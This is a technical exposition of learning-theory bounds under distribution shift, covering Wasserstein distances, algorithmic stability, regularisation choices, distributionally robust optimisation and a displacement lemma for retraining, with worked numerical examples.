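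Changing the benchmark can also leave only one shift term in the bound. Lee and Raginsky (2017), in *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances*, judge a model by its worst risk over all distributions within distance r of P. They compare empirical risk minimisation with the model whose worst risk is lowest. Moving from P to any of these distributions raises the learned model's risk by at most L_z r, and the benchmark's worst risk is at least the lowest risk on P, since P is one of these distributions. The excess worst risk is therefore at most the ordinary excess risk on P plus L_z r. The benchmark is weaker than w_Q* because it minimises the worst risk over all nearby distributions rather than the risk on Q.

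### How much stability the proof needs

Uniform stability takes the worst case over training samples, replaced examples and test points, and the theorem does not need all of that. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, list two weaker definitions beside it. Data-dependent uniform stability averages over training samples from the distribution but keeps the worst replacement and the worst test point. On-average stability also averages over the fresh example and measures the loss at that example:

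E[ℓ(A(S), z′) − ℓ(A(S′), z′)], with S and z′ drawn from P and S′ equal to S with one example replaced by z′

As the renaming argument showed, the average of this quantity over positions is the average gap on P. On-average stability on P is therefore enough for the middle move. The proof doesn't need the model to be stable at test points from Q, because it goes back to P before using stability. The supremum matters when we want a guarantee for a single training sample, because the arguments for that, such as the one by Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, rely on uniform stability. The shift moves hold for each training sample, so they need no extra argument and add the same amount to a high-probability bound on P as to an average one.

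For a convex loss and a quadratic penalty, the weaker definition improves the bound by at most a constant factor in many problems, since the proof in the previous section already bounds the supremum. It is more useful for models such as neural networks, which have no good worst-case formula. For a given dataset, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker compute limits on the parameters that training could have reached if any one example had been different. They then extend the result to the average gap, with a stated probability of error, by also considering datasets that differ from the observed one in several examples. For regularised learners they recover the usual L_w²/(λn) rate up to a constant. Such a certificate could replace β in the bound on the target gap if we also knew L_z for the network. It would not be enough for the bound on excess risk, which also requires w_S to minimise the regularised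 objective, because training a network by gradient steps does not guarantee that.

### The distance between two labelled examples

W1 depends on how we measure the distance between examples. In classification an example is a pair (x, y), and the distance has to cover changes of label as well as changes of input. Lee and Raginsky use

d(z, z′) = ‖x − x′‖ + 1[y ≠ y′]

where 1[y ≠ y′] is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they agree. Everything above works with d in place of ‖z − z′‖.

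Take the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y w·x)) with labels ±1, models with ‖w‖ ≤ B and inputs with ‖x‖ ≤ 1. The loss depends on the margin y w·x, which is positive when the model gets the label right, and its slope in the margin lies between −1 and 0. If the input moves from x to x′ and the label stays the same, the margin changes by at most B‖x − x′‖, and the loss changes by no more than that. If the label flips and the input stays put, the margin m becomes −m. Since

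log(1 + eᵐ) − log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) = m

the loss changes by exactly |w·x|, which is at most B. Making both changes in turn shows that L_z = B for the distance d. The constant L_w is 1, because the slope of the loss in w is at most ‖x‖.

Inputs and labels share the same constant here. For the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y w·x), flipping a label can change the loss by 2|w·x|, so Lee and Raginsky's constant is the larger of 2B and the rate at which the prediction changes with the input. One could instead count a change of label as a distance of 2, which brings L_z back to B and at most doubles W1. The bound contains only the product L_z W1, so a good distance weights inputs and labels in proportion to their effect on the loss.

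Because the distance includes labels, the bound covers every kind of shift. If 5% of the labels flip and the inputs stay the same, W1 is at most 0.05. Suppose instead that an illness goes from 1% of patients to 10%, while the distribution of inputs stays the same among ill patients and among healthy ones. Then W1 is at least 0.09, because the function that equals 1 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones is 1-Lipschitz under d. It is at most 0.27, because we can move 9% of the mass from healthy to ill patients, over a distance of 1 in the label and at most 2 in the input.

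Even a drastic concept shift can have a small W1. Suppose there are only two possible inputs, 0.01 apart and equally likely. Under P one always has the label +1 and the other −1, and under Q every label is reversed. We can turn P into Q by moving each input by 0.01, so W1 is 0.01. With B = 2, the logistic risk of any allowed model therefore changes by at most 0.02. The change is this small because a model of length at most 2 gives the two inputs almost the same prediction, so it could not separate them well under P either.

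Work on domain adaptation, where the learner has target inputs but usually no target labels, tends to measure the distance on inputs alone. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (2016) gives an early bound of this kind. *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2017) proves another from the dual form, assuming that one labelling function serves both distributions. Under that assumption alone, the risk can still change a lot when the input distance is small. Suppose each input has two coordinates and its label is the sign of the first. P puts all its mass on (0.01, 0.9), with label +1, and Q puts all its mass on (−0.01, 0.9), with label −1. The inputs are 0.02 apart, yet the model w = (0, 2) has logistic risk 0.15 on P and 1.95 on Q.

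*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* handles this by comparing the model with another model instead of with the labels. The predictions of a Lipschitz model, unlike labels, cannot jump between neighbouring inputs, so the input distance limits how much the disagreement between two models changes from P to Q. The reference model is the one with the lowest sum of risks on P and Q. If the loss obeys the triangle inequality, as the absolute loss does, that sum becomes an extra term in the bound. In the two-coordinate example, the two logistic risks of any model of length 2 sum to at least 1.37, so no such model does well on both distributions.

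This argument does not apply directly to the 0–1 loss, which has no finite L_z because moving an input a tiny distance across the decision boundary can change the loss by 1. If every input lies 0.001 from the boundary on the correct side, a shift of 0.002 can raise the error rate from 0 to 100%. The guarantee is therefore for the logistic or hinge risk, and any bound on the error rate has to be derived from it.

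### A worked example

The earlier example with 10,000 training examples used L_w = 1, B = 2 and λ = 0.01. These values also fit the logistic loss when inputs have length at most 1 and models have length at most 2, in which case L_z = 2. Suppose Q is P with every input shifted by the same vector of length 0.05 and every label unchanged, and that the shifted inputs still have length at most 1. A new scanner that adds the same faint pattern to every image would cause this kind of shift.

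The plan that shifts every example by the same vector moves each one a distance of 0.05, so W1 is at most 0.05. It is also at least 0.05, because the coordinate of x in the direction of the shift is a 1-Lipschitz function whose mean changes by 0.05. Li and colleagues use the same fact for normal distributions that differ only in their means, where W1 is the distance between the means.

The penalty cost and the stability term are 0.02 each, as before. The shift term is 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.2, five times as large as the other two together. If we choose λ again for each sample size, the bound is as follows:

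| n | λ | penalty cost | stability term | shift term | bound on target excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.204 |

With a hundred times more data, the total falls only from 0.24 to 0.204. If λ stayed at 0.01, the total would be 0.22, because the penalty term would not shrink. The shift term equals the other terms combined at n = 400 and makes up most of the bound for larger n.

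Under these limits, the logistic loss of an example lies between 0.127 and 2.127. The model w = 0, which needs no data, has loss 0.693 on every example, so its excess risk is at most 0.566. The learned model's bound of 0.24 is lower, but it stays below 0.566 only while the translation is shorter than about 0.13. The guarantee is weaker in terms of error rates. Suppose the best target model has the lowest possible loss, 0.127, on every example. A misclassified example has a loss of at least 0.693, so with an excess risk of 0.24 the learned model could misclassify up to 42% of target examples. Without the shift, the figure is 7%. The bound is weaker still in the illness example, where W1 is at least 0.09, so the shift term is at least 0.36 and possibly more than 1.

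Other distances can give a tighter or looser bound than W1 on the same shift. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* derives it as the special case of W1 in which any two different examples are at distance 1. The change in risk is then at most the range of the loss times the total variation. If the training inputs can take only finitely many values and the translation moves every one of them to a new value, the total variation is 1, its largest possible value. The limit on the change in risk is then 2, the full range of the loss, whereas W1 gives a limit of 0.1. But if 1% of examples jump a distance of 2 and the others stay where they are, total variation gives a limit of 0.02 and W1 gives 0.04. Chatterjee and colleagues note that, in general, W1 is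 at most the total variation times the largest distance between two examples. That largest distance is 3 for the inputs and labels here.

### The other Wasserstein distance in the stability literature

Many papers on stability use W1 for something else, which makes it easy to misread their bounds as statements about distribution shift. They measure the distance between two distributions over models. A randomised algorithm, such as stochastic gradient descent with its random picks, returns a distribution over models even when the sample is fixed, and one can ask how far that distribution moves when one training example changes. Zhu, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2023), in *Uniform-in-Time Wasserstein Stability Bounds for (Noisy) Stochastic Gradient Descent*, write ν and ν̂ for the two output distributions and use the inequality

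|E[R_P(A(S)) − R_S(A(S))]| ≤ L_w sup W1(ν, ν̂)

where the supremum runs over pairs of samples that differ in one example. The Lipschitz constant is L_w because it is the model that moves. The authors use this to show that the gap need not grow with the number of training steps, even for some non-convex losses. If the algorithm adds noise to each step, their bound for such losses shrinks towards zero as n grows. Without the noise it levels off at a positive number.

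For a deterministic learner, ν and ν̂ are point masses, and the distance between them is ‖w_S − w_S′‖. The previous section showed that this distance is at most 2L_w/(λn) for the regularised learner, so the inequality gives the familiar bound β ≤ 2L_w²/(λn).

Zhang, Liu and Tao (2018), in *An Optimal Transport View on Generalization*, use an average where Zhu and colleagues use the worst case. They measure the W1 distance between the learned model's distribution over all samples and its distribution when one training example is fixed, then average over the value of that example. In the toy case with labels ±1 and no penalty, fixing one label shifts the average label by 1/n, so the average distance is 1/n. The squared loss there has slope at most 4, which gives a bound of 4/n, twice the true gap of 2/n and about half the bound from uniform stability. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization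 Theory* (2024) conditions on the whole sample instead of one example, and allows any comparison distribution that does not depend on the data. Chatterjee and colleagues apply the idea to online learners, which update after each example. Their "Wasserstein stability" limits how far the learner's distribution over models moves from one step to the next, and they use it for dependent training data, such as a time series.

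Both distances can appear in one bound. For a randomised learner with a Lipschitz loss, the average target gap satisfies

E[R_Q(A(S)) − R_S(A(S))] ≤ L_w sup W1(ν, ν̂) + L_z W1(P, Q)

W1(ν, ν̂) is a distance between models, and it shrinks as n grows if the learner is stable. W1(P, Q) is a distance between examples and does not depend on n or the learner.

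## How strongly should one regularise when a shift is expected?

A learner that expects a shift should regularise more strongly than one that does not, and its penalty should not shrink to zero as the sample grows. The worked example in the previous section could not show this because it capped the length ‖w‖ of every model at 2 and used L_z = 2 for all of them, which made the shift term 0.2 for every value of λ. Without the cap, λ also affects the shift term, because the penalty limits ‖w‖, which is a linear model's sensitivity to changes in its input.

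### The regularisation strength in the shift term

Take the logistic loss again, with labels ±1 and inputs of length at most 1. The constant L_z for a single model w is then ‖w‖. Two models cross between P and Q in the proof of the central theorem, the learned model w_S and a fixed comparison model w, and each needs only its own constant. The shift term becomes

(E‖w_S‖ + ‖w‖) W1(P, Q)

As with the squared loss, comparing w_S with w = 0 bounds ‖w_S‖. The logistic loss of w = 0 is log 2 on every example, so the penalty (λ/2)‖w_S‖² is at most log 2, and ‖w_S‖ ≤ √(2 log 2/λ).

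In the worked example, there are 10,000 training examples, W1 is 0.05, and the comparison model has length 2. Without the cap, the learned model could be as long as 11.8 at λ = 0.01. The penalty and stability terms are still 0.02 each, but the shift term is 0.05 × (11.8 + 2) = 0.69, for a total of 0.73. This bound is useless because it exceeds even the loss of w = 0, which is log 2 ≈ 0.693.

A larger λ does better. As a function of λ, the whole bound is

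2λ + 0.0002/λ + 0.0589/√λ + 0.1

where 0.0589 is 0.05 × √(2 log 2) and the last term is the comparison model's share of the shift term. The slope is zero when

2 = 0.0002/λ² + 0.0294/λ^(3/2)

At λ = 0.061 the right side is 0.054 + 1.954 = 2.008, so the minimum is very close to that value.

| λ | penalty cost | stability term | limit on ‖w_S‖ | shift term | bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 11.8 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
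| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.007 | 6.8 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 0.061 | 0.122 | 0.003 | 4.8 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 3.7 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.001 | 2.6 | 0.23 | 0.63 |

The best λ is six times its value without a shift. It also hardly depends on n, because the stability term is now tiny. If we drop that term and write B for the length of the comparison model, the minimum is at

λ = (W1 √(2 log 2)/B²)^(2/3)

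which is 0.060 here. With unlimited data, the learner should still use this λ, and if the shift doubles, λ should rise by about 60%.

The total of 0.46 is nearly twice the 0.24 that the cap gave, and the ratio is larger for small shifts. With unlimited data and a shift of 0.005, the best λ gives a bound of 0.088, against 0.02 with the cap. The limit on ‖w_S‖ is pessimistic because it allows for a model with zero training loss and a length penalty equal to the full budget of log 2. After training we know the actual length. If w_S has length 2 at λ = 0.01, the shift from P to Q raises its own loss by at most 0.1, not 0.59.

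The logistic loss overstates the benefit of shrinking w. Multiplying w by 1/2 halves the model's sensitivity but leaves the sign of w·x unchanged, so every predicted label stays the same. A larger λ reduces the error rate on Q only if it also turns w in a better direction.

### Robust optimisation as a penalty

Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation builds the shift into the training objective. Let P̂ be the distribution that puts mass 1/n on each training example. The robust learner chooses the w that minimises the worst-case risk over a ball of radius r around P̂:

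sup { R_Q′(w) : W1(Q′, P̂) ≤ r }

This looks much harder to minimise than an average, since the ball contains infinitely many distributions. But suppose that the distributions in the ball may move the inputs anywhere and may not change any labels. For the logistic and hinge losses, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* states that the worst-case risk is then exactly

R_S(w) + r‖w‖

An equivalent identity appears in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017).

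The shift inequality with P̂ in place of P gives R_Q′(w) ≤ R_S(w) + ‖w‖ W1(Q′, P̂). The distance W1(Q′, P̂) is at most r, so the worst-case risk is at most R_S(w) + r‖w‖.

To see that nothing smaller will do, take a single training example with margin m = y w·x and loss ℓ. Split off a small mass ε from it and move that mass a distance r/ε in the direction that lowers the margin fastest. The transport cost is ε × r/ε = r, so the new distribution is in the ball. The margin of the moved mass is m − ‖w‖r/ε, and since both losses are at least minus the margin, its loss is at least ‖w‖r/ε − m. The average loss therefore rises by at least

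ε(‖w‖r/ε − m − ℓ) = r‖w‖ − ε(m + ℓ)

As ε shrinks, this approaches r‖w‖. In the worst case, then, a vanishing fraction of examples moves very far, which is an odd model of a shift. Gao's *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives the general condition for equality, which is that the space has no boundary and the loss reaches its steepest slope far away.

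The inputs in the worked example have length at most 1, so such moves are impossible and r‖w‖ can be too high. Suppose w has length 2 and every training input is y w/2, the point in the unit ball with the largest margin. In the worst case, some examples move to the opposite side of the ball, a distance of 2, where their loss is higher by 2. With r = 0.05, this can happen to 2.5% of the examples, which raises the risk by 0.05, half the penalty r‖w‖ of 0.1.

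The squared penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² also has a robust reading. Its gradient at w_S is λw_S, while the gradient of r‖w‖ is r w_S/‖w_S‖. The two are equal when

r = λ‖w_S‖

Both objectives are convex, so the model that minimises one then minimises the other on the same sample. In the worked example with the cap, λ = 0.01 and ‖w_S‖ ≤ 2, so the learner protects against a radius of at most 0.02, less than half the shift of 0.05. To reach r = 0.05, λ must be at least 0.025, which raises the bound with the cap only modestly, from 0.24 to 0.258.

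More generally, the λ that is best without a shift, 2L_w/(B√n), corresponds to a radius of at most 2L_w/√n. Gao proves that with a radius of this order, up to logarithmic factors, the worst-case risk bounds the risk on P for all models at once, apart from an error of order 1/n. Ordinary regularisation is therefore robust to a shift about as large as the one that comes from having a finite sample. This protection disappears as n grows, so a learner that faces a fixed shift needs a radius that does not shrink with n.

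Earlier guarantees used a much larger radius because they required the ball around P̂ to contain P. In m dimensions with m above 2, that radius shrinks only like n^(−1/m), so halving it in ten dimensions takes 1,024 times as much data. The central theorem avoids this slow rate because it does not use the distance from P̂ to P.

### What the unsquared norm costs in stability

The norm ‖w‖ has an exact interpretation as robust optimisation, but it isn't strongly convex because it grows linearly along any ray from the origin. The proof that β ≤ 2L_w²/(λn) requires strong convexity, so it fails for this penalty.

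A learner with an unsquared norm penalty can be unstable. Suppose every input is the number 1, the loss is the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yw), the penalty is 0.02|w|, and 5,101 of 10,001 training labels are positive. As w rises from 0 to 1, the average loss falls at a rate of 201/10,001, just above 0.02, so the learner returns w = 1. If one positive label becomes negative, the rate drops to 199/10,001, just below 0.02, and the learner returns w = 0. The loss at a negative example then changes from 2 to 1, so β is at least 1 even with 10,001 examples. The squared penalty (λ/2)w² with λ = 0.02 also returns w = 1 on the original sample, but it returns 0.995 after the change. The two penalties give the same model when r = λ‖w_S‖, but this r depends on the sample, so a learner with fixed λ behaves differently from one with fixed r when the sample changes.

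This means that uniform stability cannot supply the guarantee, but it doesn't show that the robust learner overfits, since training loss is close to risk for all linear models of bounded length at once.

We can have both properties by using both penalties. Let w_S minimise

R_S(w) + r‖w‖ + (λ/2)‖w‖²

with r at least W1(P, Q). The extra term is the same for every sample, so it cancels in the stability proof, and the average gap on P is still at most 2L_w²/(λn). For any fixed model w,

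E[R_Q(w_S)] ≤ E[R_P(w_S) + r‖w_S‖]

≤ E[R_S(w_S) + r‖w_S‖] + 2L_w²/(λn)

≤ R_P(w) + r‖w‖ + (λ/2)‖w‖² + 2L_w²/(λn)

The first line is the shift inequality, the second is stability, and the third holds because w_S minimises the objective. Going back from P to Q adds at most another r‖w‖, so

E[R_Q(w_S)] − R_Q(w) ≤ 2r‖w‖ + (λ/2)‖w‖² + 2L_w²/(λn)

The bound no longer depends on the length of the learned model. With r = 0.05, λ = 0.01 and a comparison model of length 2, it is 0.24, the same as with the cap and about half the 0.46 from the squared penalty alone. In this form, r accounts for the shift, and λ keeps the value it would have without one.

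If r is wrong, it's better for it to be too large. With r = 0.1, twice the true shift, the bound is 0.34. With r = 0.02, the learned model could have a length of up to 9.9 and a distance of 0.03 is left uncovered, so the bound is 0.48. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) gives a related guarantee for regression with neural networks: for any distribution in the ball, the excess risk is at most the excess worst-case risk plus 4r times the Lipschitz constant of the loss.

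### Sparse learners

The penalty from robust optimisation depends on how we measure the distance between inputs. If the distance is the largest change in any one coordinate, then w·x can change at a rate of up to Σⱼ|wⱼ|, and the penalty becomes r Σⱼ|wⱼ|. Regression with this penalty is known as the Lasso, which is popular because it sets many coordinates of w to exactly zero, showing which features matter. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) obtains the same penalty from an adversary who may disturb each feature's column of training values by a limited amount.

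The same paper proves that the Lasso is not uniformly stable. Suppose the Lasso returns a model w on some data set, and we give every example a second copy of each feature. Putting all the weight on the first copies or all of it on the second gives the same predictions and the same penalty, so both models are optimal. Now suppose we add a training example with label 0 whose first copies are all zero and whose second copies form a vector v. The model with weight on the first copies predicts 0 for this example, so it is still optimal. If we remove the example, the Lasso may instead return the model with weight on the second copies, which predicts w·v. Removing one example can therefore change the loss on it from zero to the loss of predicting w·v when the label is 0. This change does not shrink with n, since we can repeat the original data as often as we like.

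The proof relies on how the learner breaks ties, but this isn't essential. If we make the second copies larger by a factor of 1 + δ, with δ much smaller than 1/n, the learner strictly prefers them until we add the extra example, and the jump is almost the same.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012), in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, extend the result beyond the Lasso and conclude that a sparse algorithm cannot be stable. Adding a squared penalty to the Lasso restores the bound on β, but the learner then weights two identical features equally instead of picking one. As with the unsquared norm, an unstable algorithm can still predict well. *Robust Regression and Lasso* also proves, from robustness alone, that the Lasso's risk converges to that of the best linear model if the penalty shrinks slowly enough.

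### Bounds on the target distribution for robust learners

Most theory of robust optimisation covers either the risk on P or the worst risk in the ball. Li and colleagues instead bound the excess risk on one particular target distribution Q. They compare robust optimisation with robust satisficing, a method that starts from a tolerated loss instead of a radius. The user picks a threshold τ, equal to the lowest training loss plus a tolerance ε, and the method finds the model with the smallest k such that

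R_Q′(w) ≤ τ + k W1(Q′, P̂) for every distribution Q′

They call k the fragility. Every bound contains the environment gap, which is the lowest risk on P minus the lowest on Q, and a statistical term of order 1/√n. The remaining terms are these:

| method | shift term | price of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| plain risk minimisation | L_z W1(P, Q) | 0 |
| robust optimisation | L_z max(0, W1(P, Q) − r) | rise in worst-case risk of the best model for P within radius r |
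| robust satisficing | k W1(P, Q) | ε |

Robust optimisation reduces the distance in the shift term, and robust satisficing reduces the multiplier, since k is never more than L_z. For r up to W1(P, Q), the robust bound is no worse than the plain one, apart from the statistical terms, because robustness adds at most the L_z r that it removes from the shift term. It is better only if the best model for P is less sensitive than L_z allows. In the worked example, where L_z = 2 and W1 = 0.05, the plain shift term is 0.1. If the best model for P has length 1, the robust total at r = 0.05 is at most 0.05. If it has length 2, the guarantee may not improve. A radius of 0.1, twice the true shift, can remove the gain even for the model of length 1.

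For linear classifiers with fixed labels and unlimited inputs, robust satisficing, robust optimisation and the squared penalty all choose from one family of models. By the argument that gave the penalty r‖w‖, a model's fragility is its length ‖w‖, so robust satisficing returns the shortest model whose training loss is at most τ. Robust optimisation and the squared penalty trade off the same two quantities, length and training loss. The three methods differ in the number that the user must supply.

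The statistical terms are large. The bound for robust satisficing includes 48 L_z D/√n, where D is the largest distance between two examples. In the worked example, where D is 3, this term alone is 2.88 at n = 10,000, which is more than the largest possible loss. It falls to 0.1 only at about 8 million examples, whereas the stability term is 0.02 at 10,000.

### Choosing the strength from partial knowledge of the shift

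The right number to supply depends on what the user knows about the shift. Suppose first that the user knows its size, W1(P, Q), but not its direction. Li and colleagues set r to that size for robust optimisation, and for robust satisficing they set τ to the worst risk of the plain learner's model within that radius. The two methods then have the same price of robustness, up to statistical error, but the shift term is zero for robust optimisation and k W1(P, Q) for robust satisficing, so the comparison favours robust optimisation.

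If the user knows the direction of the shift and only guesses its size, the radius is the guessed distance, and τ is the plain learner's loss at the guessed target. Robust satisficing has the smaller shift term when the guess is at most a fraction 1 − k/L_z of the true distance, which is half when k = 1 and L_z = 2. If the guess is large enough, the ball contains Q and the shift term for robust optimisation is zero. Robust optimisation can still sacrifice more performance for robustness than robust satisficing does, because the ball also contains shifts in every other direction.

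They test these predictions on the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders stock before seeing demand. Demand for each of two products is normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 2, and the correlation between the two demands is 0.3. Each unsold unit costs 1. Each unit of unmet demand costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second, and the total order cannot exceed 105.

The usual Wasserstein ball would have no effect here. The order quantity doesn't change how steeply the cost can rise with demand, so the worst case adds the same constant to the cost of every order. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) points out that robust and plain learners then have the same minimisers at every radius. Robustness can act as a penalty only when some models are less sensitive than others. Li and colleagues therefore let only the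 mean demand move and keep the normal shape and the covariance fixed.

With known size, they drew 500 random directions for each size of shift:

- Robust optimisation had lower target cost than robust satisficing overall, and its advantage over the plain learner grew with the shift, though not in every direction.
- Robust satisficing did worse than the plain learner overall, and its losses grew as the shift did.

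When the direction of the shift was known, its true size was 16, and the guesses ranged from a third of that to four times that. The experiment used 50 sampled directions in which demand rose mainly for the second product and 50 in which it rose mainly for the first.

- When demand rose for the second product, both robust methods beat the plain learner if the guess was far too low, and robust satisficing could do better than robust optimisation. Robust optimisation was the better of the two when the guess was too high.
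- When demand rose for the first product, robust optimisation stayed close to the plain learner for small guesses and then got worse. Robust satisficing deteriorated quickly.

The capacity limit helps explain this pattern. With plenty of data, the plain learner orders about 51.3 and 51.9 units of the two products, which leaves fewer than 2 units of spare capacity. A shift of 16 is eight standard deviations of demand, so no permitted order can meet it. The robust methods can do little except move stock towards the second product, where shortages cost more, and that helps only if demand moves the same way.

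A second simulation has ten stores that can order in advance, transfer stock to each other or buy at an emergency price of 30 per unit. The true shift in mean demand has length 4, or about 1.3 units per store if spread evenly, and the standard deviation is about 7. When the guessed shift was too small, both robust methods generally cost less than the plain learner, and robust satisficing was cheapest when the guess was far too small. When advance orders cost only 5 per unit, robust optimisation bought so much stock that it cost substantially more than both alternatives. When they cost 20, it ordered less, and it could cost less than robust satisficing if the guess was too large.

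## How far does the learned model move when the training distribution changes?

The linear shift term 2L_z W1(P, Q) bounds the change in risk between P and Q separately for the learned model and the best target model, as if the two models were unrelated. But when P and Q are close, a regularised learner minimises almost the same objective under both, so the two resulting models should be close too. The two changes in risk then largely cancel. The proof that replacing one example hardly changes the model also works, with small modifications, when we replace the whole distribution.

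### From one example to a whole distribution

Suppose for now that the learner has unlimited data. Let w_P minimise F_P(w) = R_P(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² over a convex set of allowed models, and let w_Q minimise F_Q, the same objective with R_Q in place of R_P. (The starred models w_P* and w_Q* minimise risk without a penalty.) The proof needs one new condition, that the gradient of the loss in w changes at a rate of at most H when the example moves:

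‖∇ℓ(w, z) − ∇ℓ(w, z′)‖ ≤ H‖z − z′‖

This H limits the effect of moving the example, while the H in the textbook bound for smooth losses limits the effect of moving the model.

Write D for the distance ‖w_P − w_Q‖. If the loss is convex in w, the two quadratic inequalities from the stability proof hold here too:

F_P(w_Q) − F_P(w_P) ≥ (λ/2)D²

F_Q(w_P) − F_Q(w_Q) ≥ (λ/2)D²

When we add the two lines, the penalties cancel. With g(z) = ℓ(w_Q, z) − ℓ(w_P, z), the rest is

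E_P[g] − E_Q[g] ≥ λD²

Now think of walking in a straight line from w_P to w_Q. The value g(z) is the total rise in the loss at z along a walk of length D. Moving the example from z to z′ changes the slope at each step by at most H‖z − z′‖, so g changes at a rate of at most HD. The left side is therefore at most HD W1(P, Q), and dividing by λD gives the displacement lemma:

‖w_P − w_Q‖ ≤ H W1(P, Q)/λ

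Replacing one example zᵢ with z′ in a sample of size n is a special case of changing the training distribution. It moves the empirical distribution by a Wasserstein distance of at most ‖zᵢ − z′‖/n, so the learned model moves by at most H‖zᵢ − z′‖/(λn). The earlier bound of 2L_w/(λn) does not depend on how similar the two examples are. The new bound is smaller when the examples are close, as when someone corrects a slightly wrong measurement, and it can be larger when they are very different.

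The curvature is essential to the lemma. Suppose the loss is 1 + yw, with w between −1 and 1, and y is always 0.001 under P and −0.001 under Q. Without a penalty, the best model moves from −1 to 1, however small we make the two values of y. With λ = 0.01, it moves only from −0.1 to 0.1, a distance exactly equal to the lemma's bound.

### Retraining and the choice of training data

The lemma is part (a) of Theorem 3.5 in Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), *Performative Prediction*, though it looks different there because they study models that change their own data. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues assume that moving the deployed model by some distance moves the data distribution by at most ε times that distance in W1, and they show that the retrained model then moves by at most εβ/γ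 times the same distance. Their γ is the strong convexity constant, written λ here. Their β is a smoothness constant that covers H and is unrelated to uniform stability.

Repeated retraining converges if λ > εH, because each round then moves the model less than the one before. In a two-feature simulation with credit data, retraining converged when ε was small and oscillated when it was large.

A shorter proof appears in Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, which asks how to choose fine-tuning data for a language model. Strong convexity alone gives

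λ‖w_P − w_Q‖ ≤ ‖∇R_P(w_Q) − ∇R_Q(w_Q)‖

so only the difference between the average gradients under P and Q matters. The Wasserstein distance enters as an upper limit on it.

Their experiments fit this reading, although the lemma does not strictly apply because the loss of a language model is not convex. They sorted a pool of training examples into ten groups by distance from examples of a target task, trained the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2 on 500 examples from each group, and measured its loss on the target examples. The loss rose steadily with distance when they used gradients to compute it, but the relation was weak or inconsistent when they used text embeddings or the model's internal states. Lower loss did not always bring better task scores. In the nearest group, the embedding method scored higher than the gradient method on four of the five tasks.

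### A target excess that is quadratic in the shift

The same inequalities bound the price of training on P instead of Q. Since E_P[g] − E_Q[g] is at most HD W1 and F_P(w_Q) − F_P(w_P) is at least (λ/2)D²,

F_Q(w_P) − F_Q(w_Q) ≤ HD W1 − (λ/2)D² ≤ H²W1²/(2λ)

The last step holds for every D because the middle expression is largest at D = H W1/λ. Halving the shift now reduces the bound to a quarter of its previous value.

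This does not contradict the example of Li and colleagues, where the target excess of plain risk minimisation is proportional to the shift. The loss there, |1 − wz|, has a kink at wz = 1. Its gradient jumps when z crosses that point, so no finite H exists. The hinge loss also has a kink, so only the linear term is available for it.

The logistic loss has a finite H. Its gradient in w is −p y x, where p = 1/(1 + eᵐ) and m = y w·x is the margin. Moving x by a small distance δ changes the gradient by at most pδ through the factor x and by at most p(1 − p)‖w‖‖x‖δ through p. Since p ≤ 1 and p(1 − p) ≤ 1/4, inputs of length at most 1 and models of length at most 2 give H = 1 + 2/4 = 1.5. Flipping the label changes the gradient by ±x, which has length at most 1, so the same H covers label changes under the distance used earlier.

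Crossing between P and Q twice also bounds the regularised excess, by 2L_z W1, which is 4W1 here. With λ = 0.01, the two bounds compare as follows:

| W1 | quadratic bound | linear bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.04 |
| 0.02 | 0.045 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 0.4 |

The two bounds are equal at W1 = 4L_zλ/H², about 0.036. At the worked example's shift of 0.05, the quadratic bound is looser. The displacement lemma is uninformative at this shift, because it only limits the model's movement to 7.5, and two models of length at most 2 are never more than 4 apart.

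The comparison at 0.05 is sensitive to H. The value 1.5 assumes that p and p(1 − p) reach their maximums at the same p, which can't happen. The largest value of p + 2p(1 − p) is 1.125, at p = 0.75. With H = 1.125, the quadratic bound at 0.05 is 0.16 and the crossing point moves to 0.063.

The quadratic bound gets worse with more data if λ shrinks in the usual way. With λ = 2L_w/(B√n), which is 1/√n in this example, the crossing point is about 3.6/√n. At a million examples it is 0.0036, so the quadratic bound is better only for shifts of about the size that sampling error would cause.

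### Adding sampling error

Now let w_S be the model learned from n examples, and let X = F_Q(w_S) − F_Q(w_Q) be its regularised excess on Q. By the stability argument for excess risk, F_P(w_S) exceeds F_P(w_Q) by at most β on average. Passing from P to Q adds the change in the mean of ℓ(w_S, z) − ℓ(w_Q, z), which is at most H W1 d, where d = ‖w_S − w_Q‖. So

E[X] ≤ β + H W1 E[d]

To remove d, use the inequality ab ≤ a²/λ + λb²/4 with a = H W1 and b = d. Strong convexity of F_Q gives (λ/2)d² ≤ X, so λd²/4 is at most X/2. Moving that half to the left side gives

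E[X] ≤ 2β + 2H²W1²/λ

The proof is sound, but the bound is much looser than it needs to be. With unlimited data, β is zero and the bound is four times the H²W1²/(2λ) we already had.

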